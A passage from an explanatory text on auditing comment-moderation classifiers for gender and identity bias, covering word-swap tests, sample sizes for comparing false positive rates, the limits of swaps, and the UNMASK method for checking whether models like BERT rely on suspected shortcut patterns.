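Classifier C is as biased as A, but its explanation does not show this, so a developer who relied on highlights would leave it unchanged. Classifier D shows no sign of gender bias in any column, so something else must cause the false alarm, perhaps the word "never".

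The moderator should reverse the flag in all four cases, because the comment is harmless whatever the classifier relied on. The check matters more for what the platform tells the commenter. A and C are the only cases where the platform could truthfully say that the word "She" contributed to the mistake.

Step 3 needs enough comments to distinguish a real gap from chance. For two separate samples of n comments each, the standard error of the difference between false positive rates p₁ and p₂ is

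√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]

If the rates in two groups of comments are 9 and 4 per cent, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 percentage points with 100 comments per group and 1.1 points with 1,000. The 5-point gap could easily be due to chance in the smaller samples, but not in the larger ones.

Users of a commercial service can't retrain it, but they can still run the swaps as long as they score both versions of the text at the same time and record the date, the prompt and any version number.

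### Where swaps fail

Swapping gender words is informative only if the correct label stays the same. If sexism is defined to cover only women, "I hate women" and "I hate men" have different correct labels, so that pair is ruled out.

A sentence must also make sense after its gender word is swapped. Changing "Sarah said she was tired" to "Sarah said he was tired" introduces another person, so the name has to change as well. If "She is pregnant" becomes "He is pregnant", readers may take it as a joke or as a remark about a trans man. In the sarcastic comment that Dhara and Sheth examined, "Lady" precedes Hillary Clinton's name. Using a male title would require naming a male politician, and the classifier might react to the politician instead of the gender. Removing "Lady" would at least keep the person the same.

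Other words in a sentence can hide the effect of swapping a gender word. *Lost in Moderation*, by Hartmann and colleagues, tested commercial services and found that identity terms had less effect when the rest of the sentence already scored high. A developer should therefore include test sentences with middling scores, or compare raw scores before the classifier converts them into probabilities.

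A small swap effect also doesn't rule out unfair false alarms. Google's service had extremely high false positive rates for texts about Muslims, yet swapping Muslim identity terms changed its scores less than Hartmann and colleagues had expected. They suggest that the service reacted to related words such as "Islam". They found that female terms raised hate speech scores only slightly across the services. Indirect bias could still cause false alarms, so the check includes false positive rates on whole comments.

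### Testing suspected shortcuts with UNMASK

Developers can automate part of this check. UNMASK, the system that Ravuru and Srivastava used to find patterns in Civil Comments, separates patterns that merely occur with a label from patterns that change a classifier's prediction.

It first looks at texts where a pattern points to the wrong label. If the pattern is "gay" and the associated label is "toxic", these are the harmless comments with "gay". UNMASK continues only if the classifier predicts "toxic" for them more often than for a control group without the word. One language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern, a program confirms that it is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label has not changed. The system finally compares the classifier's scores:

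Δp = probability of "toxic" after the edit − probability before it

Under UNMASK, a classifier counts as relying on the pattern if the average Δp is clearly below zero. The method is a more flexible version of a swap test because the edit can restructure a sentence and doesn't need a matching word for another group. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, a certain combination of "always" or "every" with "never" or "no" raised the odds of the label "contradiction" tenfold, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. A developer who skipped the extra test and looked only at the training data would have wrongly suspected both models of relying on it.

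For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 13 word patterns on two film-review datasets and found that BERT relied on none of them. They regard this as the correct result, because sentiment words express what the classifier is supposed to measure. But replacing "wonderful" with another favourable word should leave the score high even if the classifier used "wonderful". The test shows that the classifier didn't need that exact word, but a highlight on it could still be faithful.

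The same limitation affects identity terms. If an edit changes "a gay couple" to "two husbands", the topic stays the same, so a classifier that reacts to it may give the same score. Because UNMASK missed "male" and "female" in Civil Comments, a developer worried about gendered words would have to add them by hand.

Removing even a confirmed shortcut is not always safe. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT to rely less on the patterns that UNMASK had found, then compared it with a version trained the same way using a simple list of insults. The UNMASK version was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identity groups, including women and men, but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight.
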